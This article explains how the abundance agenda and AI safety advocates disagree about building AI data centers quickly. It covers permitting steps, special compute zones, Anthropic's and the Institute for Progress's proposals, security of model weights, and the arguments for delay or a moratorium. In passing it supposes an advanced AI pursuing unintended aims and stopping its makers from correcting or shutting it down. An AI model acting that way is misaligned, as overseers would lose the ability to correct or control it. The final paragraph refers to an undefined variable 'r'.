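# The Abundance Agenda and AI Slowdown: The Dispute over Fast Data Center Building among Safety Advocates and Policy Thinkers

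## The abundance agenda, AI safety and the building of data centers

The abundance agenda is a political program that seeks more housing, energy and infrastructure in the United States by removing rules and procedures that block building. AI safety is a field of research and advocacy concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Their concerns overlap on data centers, the warehouses full of chips where companies train and run AI models. A large data center can draw as much electricity as a city, and building one requires time-consuming approvals from several levels of government. Abundance supporters usually see that time as wasted. AI safety advocates are divided. Some want to remove the delays, some welcome them, and some think construction is the wrong thing to argue about.

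### Where the abundance agenda comes from

The abundance agenda began with housing. During the 2010s, a movement of renters, economists and local activists took the name YIMBY, for "yes in my backyard". They argued that cities such as San Francisco and New York were expensive because zoning rules made apartments illegal or very slow to build, and they wanted to relax those rules. They have since had considerable success. New York's "City of Yes", the city's largest zoning reform since 1961, cut parking requirements and made it easier to convert offices into homes. City planners expect it to add 80,000 homes over 15 years, although Berger and Reid (2025), in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, concede that New York needs hundreds of thousands.

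The argument then spread to clean energy. The environmental laws of the 1970s gave citizens ways to stop highways, dams and refineries, and opponents could use the same laws against solar farms or transmission lines for wind power. Derek Kaufman, a former Wall Street executive who founded the nonprofit Inclusive Abundance, told Semafor, in an argument aimed at Democrats, that the way to deal with climate change is to build wind, solar, nuclear, geothermal and batteries as fast as possible, so procedures that make this hard work against progressives' own goals.

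The movement had held its first conference in Washington by October 2024, and its best-known text, *Abundance*, by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, came out in March 2025. Klein and Thompson mainly criticize their fellow liberals, who, they argue, became good at stopping harmful projects and then found that the same procedures stopped the homes, trains and power lines they wanted. At a forum on the subject held by SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, Kaufman made the general claim that some scarcity is real, but much of America's is "self-imposed".

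The abundance agenda makes an empirical claim, that procedure causes much of the delay in building, and a moral claim, that the country would be better off if the delayed projects were built. Hardly anyone in the movement doubts the moral claim about apartments, but some safety advocates deny it about data centers for frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). Extending the housing argument to AI therefore requires the further premise that the country would be better off with these data centers.

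The movement has a left and a right wing. In *Abundance Is a Bipartisan Project*, Barro (2025) says Klein's version rests on liberal values such as lowering carbon emissions, while Chris Barnard, who leads a conservative environmental group, wants an abundance of "faith, family, flag and virtue". Barro thinks people overstate the gap. On policy, Barnard asks for smaller minimum lot sizes and fewer parking mandates, which liberal housing advocates also want. The wings differ more on energy because they disagree about fossil fuels. Still, Representatives Scott Peters, a Democrat, and Brett Guthrie, a Republican, found a lot of common ground on permitting reform, which aims to make energy easier to produce and transmit.

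Critics on the left answer that procedure also protects people. A reviewer in The Sling (2025), a competition policy website hostile to the abundance movement, grants that red tape has drawbacks but adds that it can restrain the worst impulses of those in power. The reviewer had the Trump administration in mind, but some safety advocates would make much the same argument about AI companies.

### What safety advocates fear, and why compute matters to them

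Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the AI safety field, listed the dangers of advanced AI as misuse, accidents and drastic societal change, any of which could be catastrophic. Misuse includes a terrorist getting a model's help with a biological weapon. The accident that worries safety advocates most is a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and is capable enough to stop them from correcting it or shutting it down.

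Many of them also think there is little time. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) writes that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, citing the rise of coding agents and the revenue growth of AI companies. The text acknowledges that these projections are uncertain and argues that most of the foundation's work is worth doing on longer timelines too. The timeline matters a great deal to the dispute over construction, because a two-year delay to a data center would take up most of the decisive period if that period is the next three years, but only a small part of it if it is the next thirty.

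Compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run models, matters to this dispute because more compute has reliably produced more capable AI. *Compute in America* (2024), the first part of a series by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants to speed up science and industry, reports that the basic design of the best language models changed little between GPT-1 in 2018 and 2024, while the compute used to train them grew by a factor of a million. It also reports that training compute for the most capable AI models of all kinds doubled about every six months from 2010.

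Compute is also the part of AI that a government can most easily control. Anyone can copy an algorithm unnoticed in seconds, but chips are physical objects from a handful of manufacturers, and a building that holds a hundred thousand of them is hard to hide. Some safety work therefore focuses on hardware. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025), by the safety research group FAR.AI, describes an April 2025 conference in Washington where more than 150 researchers and policymakers discussed chip-tracking devices, secure facilities for testing models, and AI's growing demand for energy. The organizers hoped that such tools could serve both progress and safety.

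### From land purchase to running chips

In 2024 the Institute for Progress compared the power use of a single AI data center, at tens of megawatts, to that of a city of 100,000 people. It compared the power use of a campus of several data centers to the output of a large nuclear reactor, about one gigawatt (a thousand megawatts). The institute was already planning for five-gigawatt campuses.

A developer who wants to build a one-gigawatt data center looks for several hundred acres near a high-voltage line, and preferably a gas pipeline. Because the site is worth little without power, the developer often buys an option on the land before buying the land, and calls the local utility early to ask how much electricity it can supply and when.

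Counties and cities control zoning. If the local code already allows data centers on the parcel, the developer needs little more than a site plan and building permits. Otherwise local officials have to rezone the land or grant a special permit, usually after public hearings where neighbors can object to the noise, the water use or the likely effect on their power bills. The elected board can vote no or temporarily stop accepting applications.

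The National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, which took effect in 1970, is the abundance movement's favorite example of harmful procedure, but it governs only the decisions of federal agencies. It does not cover a data center on private land that needs no federal permit and takes no federal money. It applies when the developer builds on federal land, fills a wetland under a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, accepts a federal loan, or needs a power line across a national forest. The agency in charge must then study the environmental effects before it decides, though it can skip the detailed study for routine categories of action. If it is unsure whether the effects are significant, it writes an environmental assessment, and if they are significant, it writes a full environmental impact statement. Since 2023, Congress has allowed one year for an assessment and two for a full statement,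 with extensions possible. NEPA requires the agency to study and disclose the effects but not to pick the cleaner option, so opponents who go to court argue that the agency did not study the effects thoroughly enough. California, New York and some other states have their own review laws, which can also cover local decisions.

State or local agencies issue air permits, mostly under the federal Clean Air Act. Nearly every data center keeps diesel generators for blackouts, and some burn gas on site for their main power supply. A large new source of pollution needs a permit before construction starts, and the act gives the agency up to a year to rule on a complete application.

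The utility also has to check whether its lines and substations can carry a data center's load, and for a gigawatt they often cannot. New power plants must join an interconnection queue, the waiting list for connecting to the grid. The grid operator studies how each plant would affect the network and which upgrades its owner must pay for, and when one project drops out, the operator may have to redo the calculations for others. Large customers such as data centers wait too, often in a separate process run by the utility. If a new transmission line is needed, state regulators have to approve the need for it and its route. A line through three states can need approval from each, plus the consent of landowners or a legal power to override them.

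Opponents can sue at almost any stage. A neighbor can challenge a rezoning because the county gave faulty notice, and an environmental group can challenge a federal review or an air permit. A judge who agrees may send the decision back to the agency to redo. Even a weak case can lead lenders to delay financing.

Friction is the delay that permits, reviews, lawsuits, zoning and grid queues impose on construction, whatever their purpose. "Time to power" is a narrower term for the time between a project's approval and its chips running, so it excludes the fight over approval. Many of the steps happen at the same time, so the slowest one determines when the project is finished. A reform that shortens any other step saves the developer very little time.

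People who agree on little else identify electricity as the slowest step. The Institute for Progress concluded in 2024 that new power capacity was the key technological barrier to building five-gigawatt clusters within five years. A second article in The Sling, an attack on the abundance movement, contends that the interconnection backlog holds back renewable energy far more than NEPA does. Both claims come from advocates, and the article is about wind and solar farms rather than data centers, so their agreement is only suggestive. The institute preferred "behind-the-meter" generation, in which power plants on the data center's own site avoid the wait for a grid connection. But a developer who burns gas on site faces a harder air permit process. Avoiding one source of delay often adds another, and an estimate of what one reform would save has to allow for that.

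### Shared money and shared people

Coefficient Giving funds both movements. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

Coefficient Giving funded abundance causes before they had that label. When Berger and Reid announced the Abundance and Growth Fund in March 2025, they said the foundation had given almost $27 million to housing reform since 2015 and more than $20 million since 2021 to speed up science and technology. The fund was to spend at least $120 million over three years, half from Good Ventures and half from other donors, including Patrick Collison, who helped start the related Progress Studies movement. Coefficient Giving now lists energy abundance among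 the fund's areas, along with housing, innovation and support for the abundance movement.

The AI safety budget is much bigger than the abundance fund and is growing faster. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, nearly three times the abundance fund's three-year commitment.

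The abundance agenda and AI safety overlap at the Institute for Progress. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* lists a founding grant of $2,215,000 from October 2021. Open Philanthropy made three more grants in 2023, worth $9,341,660 over three years. All four came from its innovation policy budget, not its AI risk budget. Among the institute's other backers, Giving Green supports it on climate grounds, and its *Institute for Progress* (2025) describes that support as a way to get transmission lines and clean energy built. One of the three goals the institute set for AI infrastructure in 2024 was better security for the models inside it, which is also a concern of safety advocates.

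Open Philanthropy gave the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank active in the abundance movement, $552,500 in June 2023 for policy work to improve AI safety, and later added a $423,500 "exit grant". It classed both grants under potential risks from advanced AI. Oddly, it did the same with a $10,000 grant to the Inclusive Abundance Initiative for the Abundance Conference, though the event's stated purpose was to tackle scarcity in housing, energy and infrastructure. For the 2025 conference, Good Ventures lists a $50,000 grant to the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favors technology and building, which came from the abundance fund instead. These grants are small for such a foundation.

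The 2025 conference took place in Washington on September 4 and 5. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the Breakthrough Institute organized it and the foundation's own director, Zach Graves, was co-chair. The foundation counted 13 co-hosts beforehand. Trembath (2025), who helped organize the event, counted fifteen afterwards, with nine sponsors and more than 600 people. Barro names eight groups behind it:

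- from the center-left, the Niskanen Center, Inclusive Abundance, YIMBY Action and Employ America;
- from the center-right, the Institute for Progress, the R Street Institute, the Foundation for American Innovation and the American Conservation Coalition.

The Institute for Progress would probably object to being on that list, since its funders describe it as bipartisan or nonpartisan. Trembath also lists the Federation of American Scientists as a co-host and names effective altruism among the traditions that contribute to the movement.

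Staff overlap as well. In July 2026 Caleb Watney, who had co-founded the Institute for Progress and managed its AI work, moved to Coefficient Giving, the foundation that had helped start the institute. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he is in charge of both its work on U.S. AI policy and the Abundance and Growth Fund, whose director, Matt Clancy, is also a former member of the institute. Watney justifies joining the two by arguing that almost every policy goal, from AI to housing to energy, depends on wiser and more capable institutions. Both safety advocates who want a strong regulator and builders who want permits in six months could agree with that argument.

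The Revolving Door Project, a left-wing pressure group, is more critical of such ties. In its *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), director Jeff Hauser accuses wealthy people with an interest in deregulation of promoting an old agenda under a fashionable name. Trembath replied that the movement grew from the bottom up, saying "we found each other." The grants fit a more modest explanation, that one large funder had two sets of concerns and often met the same organizations while pursuing both. They don't show what a grantee thinks about data centers. Coefficient Giving also funds information that any side can use, including a public tracker of data centers, for which Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $2.74 million from it in March 2026.

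### Three positions on construction

The public argument often confuses a moratorium with a pause. A moratorium is a temporary legal ban on new data center construction or permits, and companies could keep training models in their existing data centers while it lasted. A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI models, but data center construction could continue.

People who take the risks of AI seriously hold three positions on data center construction. Some want to remove obstacles to it, through proposals such as "special compute zones", so that companies build the most powerful systems in the United States and other democracies, under good security. Others value the obstacles because they slow AI development, or want a legal halt to construction like the one in the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A third group wants governments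 to regulate or pause AI itself without restricting construction.

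## The case for building AI data centers quickly in the United States

Some people who worry about powerful AI still want data centers built faster. They expect companies to build powerful AI somewhere within a few years, whatever any one country does. They argue that if this happens in the United States, an elected government can regulate the companies, and its intelligence agencies can help protect the systems from theft. If power lines and permits take too long, the companies may build in the Persian Gulf instead, or China may get ahead.

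Most of this case comes from two 2025 documents. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote one for the Institute for Progress, as the last part of its *Compute in America* series. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the other. The two documents recommend many of the same legal changes but differ on what AI companies should owe the public in return.

### Special compute zones

The Institute for Progress proposed "special compute zones", regions where the federal government would help companies quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts. A cluster is a group of computers connected to work on one job, such as training a model. Together the zones would eventually hold tens to hundreds of gigawatts.

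OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 chips that drew about 30 megawatts. When Fist and Datta wrote in early 2025, a five-gigawatt cluster would have been around 50 times larger than the biggest one running, but according to press reports, Microsoft and OpenAI were already planning one for as early as 2028.

Zones make sense for training because training can happen wherever there is enough electricity, while a data center that answers users' questions works best near the users. In *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the plan, Fist adds that if the government concentrates on a few places, fewer parties have to agree and companies can share the cost of electrical infrastructure. He suggests federal land, where local governments have little control, as well as existing nuclear sites, coal plants about to close, and places with strong sun or hot rock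 underground.

Fist and Datta's figures also show why AI companies care much more about getting power soon than about getting it cheaply. In 2024 a data center cost about $45,000 to build for each Nvidia H100 chip inside it. Spread over the chip's four-year life, that is $11,250 a year, while the electricity to run the chip costs about $550 a year. Leaving a chip idle for a month therefore wastes more money than a year and a half of its electricity costs. On these numbers, it was reasonable for Microsoft to agree to pay above the market price for 20 years to get a reactor at Three Mile Island restarted.

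Gulf governments understood this too, and offered AI companies cheap fossil fuels and money from trillion-dollar state investment funds, so the companies would not have to pay construction costs up front. Fist and Datta expected data centers in the United Arab Emirates to use three times as much power in 2026 as in 2022.

### Where five gigawatts would come from

The chips in a training cluster are so expensive that they have to run day and night. They therefore need "firm" power, which does not stop when the sun sets or the wind drops. The Institute for Progress wanted the government to help every kind of power plant that could provide firm power, because each kind had a serious drawback.

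Coal was the most readily available power source. American companies planned to retire 74 coal plants, with a combined capacity of 35 gigawatts, by the end of 2029, but could keep them open for data centers. Fist and Datta disliked the pollution and thought the plants would not supply enough power. They were more interested in the sites, whose existing grid connections cleaner plants could use.

They expected natural gas to supply most of the power in the short term. A company can build an efficient gas plant in as little as three years, but only if it can get a turbine, and GE Vernova, the world's largest turbine manufacturer, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Gas is also a long-term financial risk for an AI company. A plant takes up to 20 years to pay for itself, but the data center's owner will replace the chips after about four years and may then prefer to move somewhere with cheaper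 power.

Nuclear reactors produce power around the clock without carbon emissions, but the most recent American plant, Vogtle in Georgia, opened seven years late and $17 billion over budget.

For the longer term, the institute favors advanced geothermal power. A company drills into hot rock, fractures it, pumps cold water down one well and brings hot water up through two others. Fist and Datta assume that each set of three wells yields 10 megawatts, so a five-gigawatt cluster needs 500 sets, or 1,500 wells. Oil and gas companies drilled far more than that in every major shale region in the previous five years, and about 61% of their workers have skills that transfer directly. This is good evidence that the rigs and crews exist, but weaker evidence that the wells will deliver the power. The pilot project they cite, by the company Fervo, produced only 3.5 megawatts, and they concede that nobody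 had yet run such a system at the scale of a normal power station.

Companies with untested technology also struggle to raise money, even when customers want the electricity. NuScale, the first company to get American approval for a small modular reactor, agreed to sell a group of Utah utilities 26% of a plant's output. After interest rates and the cost of materials rose, NuScale asked the utilities to take 80% at a price about 50% higher, and they refused. Fist and Datta call this the cost of uncertainty. Investors who can't estimate how long a permit will take, or what a new kind of reactor will cost, either demand a very high return or don't invest. The institute wanted the government to take on some of that risk through loans and reduce the rest by making permits more predictable.

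The abundance agenda's claim that procedure causes much of the delay explains only part of the problem, because faster environmental reviews do not increase the supply of gas turbines.

### The legal tools

Fist and Datta wanted the president to act without waiting for Congress. He would appoint a "czar" to coordinate the agencies, which would start by taking inventory of federal land and old energy sites. The Department of Energy could then use an existing loan program to turn a closing coal plant, for example, into a cleaner source of power for a cluster.

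Their most powerful tool is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Under Title I, he could require manufacturers to fill orders for data center turbines, transformers and switchgear before others. This would help data centers a lot, but it would not add turbines in the short run, so some other buyer, such as a utility, would have to wait longer.

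Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president lend money to strategic industries "without regard to the limitations of existing law". The Institute for Progress thought this clause might allow the government to shorten or waive NEPA's environmental reviews, and even to override state environmental rules and local zoning. That would be a big change, because agencies had until then done NEPA reviews for their projects under the act, as federal regulations required. Fist and Datta expected judges to defer to the president on national security, which is plausible but untested for a commercial data center.

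They listed several narrower exemptions as well:

- NEPA's emergency rules let an agency replace the usual review with a quicker arrangement.
- The secretary of defense can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act.
- An agency can keep the environmental review of a classified project secret, which makes it harder for opponents to sue.

The least drastic option is NEPA's existing exemption for routine actions, called a categorical exclusion. Agencies used exclusions for over 99.5% of federal highway projects in the 2022 fiscal year. Fist and Datta wanted new ones for the early steps of a power project that have little effect on the environment, such as design work and buying materials. Under the existing rules, the Department of Energy had to finish the whole review before paying out any of a federal loan, so a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars preparing to build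 a reactor before it received any of the money. With an exclusion, the department could pay out the loan in stages. The company would still have to obey the Clean Water Act and meet the nuclear regulator's requirements.

The public would give up much more under some of these proposals than under others. Few people would mind an earlier loan for design work, but more would probably object to a secret review of a five-gigawatt industrial site. Its proponents openly say that one advantage of such a review is that it limits lawsuits.

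### Security in exchange for power

The plan's measures against theft should appeal most to safety advocates. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but someone who steals its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, can run it for comparatively little. The Institute for Progress believed that American AI companies could not stop the best state-backed hackers. It cited RAND, a research organization that advises the government, which concluded in a 2024 study that adequately protecting the weights would take much more investment than the companies seemed likely to make.

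Fist and Datta call this underinvestment in security a market failure. To defend itself against a foreign intelligence service, a company has to vet its staff, check its hardware for tampering and restrict access to its own systems, which costs money and slows research. Much of the benefit goes to other people, because a foreign government could use a stolen model against anyone. But the company pays the full cost and may fall behind a rival that doesn't take these measures. Its rivals face the same choice, so all the companies spend too little.

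The institute preferred a trade to a simple requirement for better security, because the government controls what AI companies most want, quick access to power. A company that accepted loans and fast permits would have to meet strict security standards, including the Pentagon's highest level of certification for contractors. If every leading company took the deal, none would fall behind the others by being careful. The federal government has made such trades before. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories, lets the Commerce Department take back money from companies that break its security conditions.

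The institute believes existing standards would not be enough and companies lack the expertise to go much further alone, so the government would have to help them too. Intelligence agencies would warn the operators about threats, screen employees, track chip shipments and stage attacks on the data centers to find weaknesses.

The trade gives the government no leverage over a company that can get its own turbines and find a county willing to host it. A safety advocate might object more fundamentally that the conditions address only theft and sabotage, so a company could meet all of them and still train a model that pursues aims of its own. Good security helps with that danger indirectly, since a careful developer's precautions accomplish little if a careless one can steal the model, but it can't replace testing the model.

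### Anthropic's plan

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 to focus more on safety, has lobbied for faster permits. In a March letter to the White House science office, Anthropic (2025) said it expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It defined this as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on a task for days or weeks. It warned that if American companies could not get enough power at home, they might train these systems or store their weights in authoritarian countries, whose governments could steal them or threaten to cut off access. Anthropic asked for 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027.

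In July, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) predicted that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts in 2028, a later date than the company had given before. It expected a single frontier training run to use a two-gigawatt data center in 2027 and a five-gigawatt one in 2028. With a handful of companies competing, frontier training alone would take 20 to 25 gigawatts. Inference, the everyday running of finished models for users, would take about as much power or more.

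Such forecasts are uncertain. In 2023, one leading estimate was that AI data centers worldwide would need 14 to 19 gigawatts by 2028. In 2025, RAND's estimate was 117 gigawatts. Anthropic acknowledges that experts disagree, but notes that the United States accounts for almost half of the power that data centers use worldwide. Almost half of RAND's figure would be a little over 50 gigawatts.

Anthropic calculates that it needs nearly all its approvals by 2026 to meet its 2028 target, because a gigawatt-scale data center can take up to two years to build. But a new power plant typically waits four to six years for a grid connection, and a new transmission line takes more than ten years on average. China added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which seldom run at full power, so the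 gap in actual electricity was smaller. Anthropic says America should know how fast its rival can build, but should not copy China's permitting process.

Anthropic's report has two "pillars". The first covers the few very large sites that frontier training needs. The government would lease military and Department of Energy land to AI companies, near other federal land where they could get power. Projects on federal land avoid state and local zoning, which Anthropic considers one of the most common reasons that energy projects fail. They must instead go through review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Anthropic thinks this is well worth it, because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but can do little about a county's. Agencies could study the general effects of data centers before anyone picked a site, then reuse that study for each project.

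For transmission lines, the Department of Energy would become a partner in the project. A 2005 law would then let it approve the line in place of state regulators, but only in the western and southwestern regions the law covers. For grid connections, Anthropic hoped utilities would cut the wait to two or three years by reviewing projects in batches and letting companies connect sooner if they agreed to use less power on days of peak demand. If that failed, the president could use the Defense Production Act to order a utility to connect a training site. Anthropic describes this as a last resort, whereas the Institute for Progress built its plan around the act.

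The second pillar is for inference, which needs many smaller data centers near their users. Anthropic asks for quicker permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear plants across the country, loan guarantees for makers of transformers and circuit breakers, government stockpiles of that equipment, and more training for electricians. These proposals are very close to the ordinary abundance agenda. For example, geothermal developers on federal land sometimes need one NEPA review to lease the land and another to build the plant, and Anthropic would combine the two.

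*Build AI in America* does not make any of this help conditional on protecting the models. Anthropic wanted both faster approval for buildings and rules for AI models, but it kept the two requests separate. In its March letter, it asked the government to write security standards for AI data centers and use federal purchasing to reward companies that met them. It also wanted government testing of powerful models and tighter export controls on chips. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic's response to the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, added that developers should have to report publicly on their safety tests.

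Anthropic also had a financial interest in fast permits. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion investment in data centers, starting in Texas and New York (Anthropic, 2025), and slow permits would cost it a great deal of money. This is a reason to check the premises of its arguments, since Anthropic would probably have wanted fast permits even if it had no views about China. It doesn't make the arguments wrong, and many people with no stake in the company share its worry about authoritarian governments.

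In November 2024, before either document, OpenAI made a similar proposal with less attention to risk. It suggested "AI economic zones", in which states and the federal government would speed up approvals for AI infrastructure. It also suggested that a state might ask for a share of the new computing power for its public universities in return for its support. Such an arrangement would make the zones more popular but would not make models harder to steal.

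### Three premises

The case for building quickly depends on the claims that powerful AI is coming anyway, that where it is built determines who governs it, and that democracies will govern it better. All three could be partly true and still not justify the policy.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the idea that AI is coming anyway central to his thinking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously, because careful training and testing can make the risks much smaller. On this view, a careful company that stays out of the race leaves it to others. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, although it called that lead fragile. A country with that large a share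 has a lot of influence over when powerful AI arrives, even if it has none over whether it does, and the timing is very important to safety advocates who want more time for research.

The case for locating data centers in the United States rests partly on security and partly on control over the technology. The Institute for Progress points out that American intelligence agencies have more resources than any others and can respond to attacks on American soil. A model must be trained before it can be used, so the country that hosts the training can oversee it, and Fist adds that this country can refuse to share the trained model with its adversaries. Anthropic's *Investing in energy to secure America's AI future* goes further, claiming that the country that controls the energy for frontier AI will shape the future of democratic values.

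Besides hosting data centers, the United States can exert control by restricting the sale of advanced chips. Fist and Datta mention a January 2025 rule that capped the number of chips many foreign data centers could receive. They count it as a reason for companies to build in America, but it also shows that Washington has some say over data centers elsewhere. Hosting a data center gives a government only the opportunity to oversee what happens inside, and it still has to pass laws and hire inspectors to do so.

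Anthropic's *Policy* page argues that governments accountable to their people check how anyone uses a powerful technology, and that without such checks AI could become a tool of surveillance and repression. Hardly anyone in this debate would rather have the Chinese government in charge. But some of the legal tools would weaken the checks that make a democracy preferable, by taking zoning decisions away from elected local boards and, in the institute's version, hiding some environmental reviews from the public. A supporter could answer that the president and Congress are elected too, and that a national question should not depend on one county. That answer is fair if the national government goes on to regulate AI.

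This premise also supports building in other democracies. Anthropic accepts that, and says it is exploring data centers in democratic countries outside the United States. A permit delay in Virginia that sends a project to Australia would hurt the American economy but would do little to help authoritarian governments.

### Anthropic's position in 2026

Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases*, from February 2026, repeats that the country needs to build data centers quickly and again calls for permitting reform. It adds a commitment that the company will pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers require and cover the electricity price increases they cause for other customers. It keeps the forecast of 50 gigawatts but replaces the 2028 deadline with "the next several years".

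By June, Amodei wanted much stricter rules for AI itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that independent testers examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring about the other three sooner. The government could block a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their weights with strong security. If Congress passed such a law, the bargain behind special compute zones would be less necessary, because companies would have to maintain good security whether or not they wanted a permit.

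He did not extend this caution to construction. He described public hostility to data centers as largely an outlet for wider economic fears about AI, and thought the answer was to address those fears directly. In mid-2026, Anthropic's policy page still said that the permitting rules for power plants and transmission lines had to change.

Then, in September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. He still thought that if careful developers refused to build AI, they would either deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

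Amodei followed this with a second essay at the end of November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop better ones. Amodei proposed a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of these is a limit on building data centers, and he called a complete halt to AI progress "infeasible and undesirable".

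Critics can point to Anthropic's own pace. One group found in November that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

Someone can want both slower AI and faster construction. A limit on the pace of AI development only works where a government can enforce it, so people who want one have an extra reason to keep the largest computing clusters in countries that might adopt it. Companies also need data centers to serve customers and do safety research, as well as to train new models. But *Build AI in America* based its case for urgency largely on a forecast that frontier training runs would need five gigawatts each by 2028. If Anthropic now wants the frontier to advance more slowly, it has less reason to treat that date as a deadline, unless it expects its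 rivals to keep to the original schedule.

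## The case for valuing delay in construction

Anthropic now wants AI to advance more slowly and data centers to be built faster. Some people who share its fears think these goals conflict. They argue that if the next models need five-gigawatt clusters, every zoning fight and late transformer delivery postpones those models a little, so safety advocates who help speed up construction work against their own cause.

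Some people welcome construction delays that happen for other reasons, such as neighbors' objections to noise or a sold-out turbine factory, because they slow AI as a side effect. Others want lawmakers to order a halt and set the terms for ending it. A person can support either kind of delay without the other, because the two have different downsides and are controlled by different people.

### Delay by accident and delay by law

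Data center construction already faces plenty of accidental delay. Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that stalled or failed in the first three months of 2026. Over the same months, the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833. Scarce electrical equipment also causes delays. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* cites it as one reason for a Bloomberg forecast that almost half of the year's American data center projects would run late or never happen.

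These figures probably overstate the effect on frontier AI. They count short postponements together with abandoned projects, and many of the data centers would have been used to serve customers rather than to train new models.

Safety advocates who value this friction can act on that view simply by declining to lobby for special compute zones, while still supporting new apartments. Electricity is a harder case because a new reactor, or a transmission line that brings wind power to a city, can also supply a data center. Someone who consistently valued the friction would have to be lukewarm about much of the abundance movement's clean energy program.

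Accidental delay is also poorly targeted. A county board stops the project near the most houses, which may not be the one that will train the most dangerous model, and the developer can try the next county. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* mentions a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. The institute, a critic of the AI industry, calls this a collective action problem and concludes that the federal government should act. It is mostly concerned about power bills, which rise across a utility's whole territory wherever the data center is built, but the same reasoning applies equally to catastrophic risk.

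The bigger weakness of accidental delay is that nobody has promised to use the time for anything, and no official can offer to end the delay in exchange for safety tests. It ends when turbine makers catch up with demand, whether or not anyone has learned to control AI by then.

A legal halt can come with conditions. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) bases its whole case for a moratorium on this, treating it as leverage to force democratic control over AI and not as a goal in itself. Local campaigners reason the same way. In Truthdig's *The Data Center Backlash Uniting America*, Raj Mirpuri, a machine learning researcher who organized in Seattle, one of many cities with a moratorium, explains that the campaign is slowing the industry in order to write rules on transparency, energy and water. But a national halt needs a majority in Congress, unlike friction, which requires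 no vote.

### Why a safety advocate might want the time

A government that wants to slow AI needs a target it can find, and a gigawatt data center is too big to build in secret. Officials such as building inspectors and utility regulators already have the legal powers they need to stop construction. A limit on training is harder to enforce because someone has to work out what the chips inside the building are doing.

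David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a pause, agrees in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that AI is a physical thing that governments can stop. He points out that AI development is a multi-trillion-dollar investment in chips, not a force of nature. Yet he thinks a moratorium on new data centers "isn't enough" and wants governments to control the chips. He and his coauthors propose ending production of chips that can train models and replacing them with chips that can only run approved models. This is a reasonable amendment to the argument from visibility, because far fewer companies make advanced chips than construct buildings, and a construction ban doesn't affect the chips that already exist.

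Supporters also say that delay gives researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI and legislatures time to write laws. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objects that supporters cannot name any mechanism by which going slower produces more care. This objection has some merit. A two-year delay to a data center does not lead a company to hire more safety researchers, and it may leave the ones it has with less computing power, since there is less to share.

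The objection goes too far, because academics and lawmakers outside the companies work at their own pace and will have finished more of that work if dangerous models arrive later. Companies can use time well too, as Anthropic did with its recent training delay. But Anthropic chose to delay, and a company waiting for a substation has no particular reason to use its delay that way.

Another argument for delay is that nobody knows how dangerous the next few generations of models will be, and building too soon would be harder to undo than waiting. The country can still build a delayed data center if the danger turns out to be small, but it may have no chance to recover if it builds too soon and people lose control of an AI system.

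A year's delay is worthwhile if the loss from a catastrophe, multiplied by the amount the delay reduces its probability, is greater than what people lose by waiting, in medicines, income and so on. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as losing a year of AI's benefits, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than one hundredth of a percentage point.

The apparently overwhelming case for delay depends on r being positive. If slower construction raised the probability of catastrophe by the same tiny amount, for example by giving a more careless developer the lead, the same arithmetic would make a strong case against delay. An advocate of delay therefore has to be fairly confident that it reduces the risk, even if very unsure by how much.

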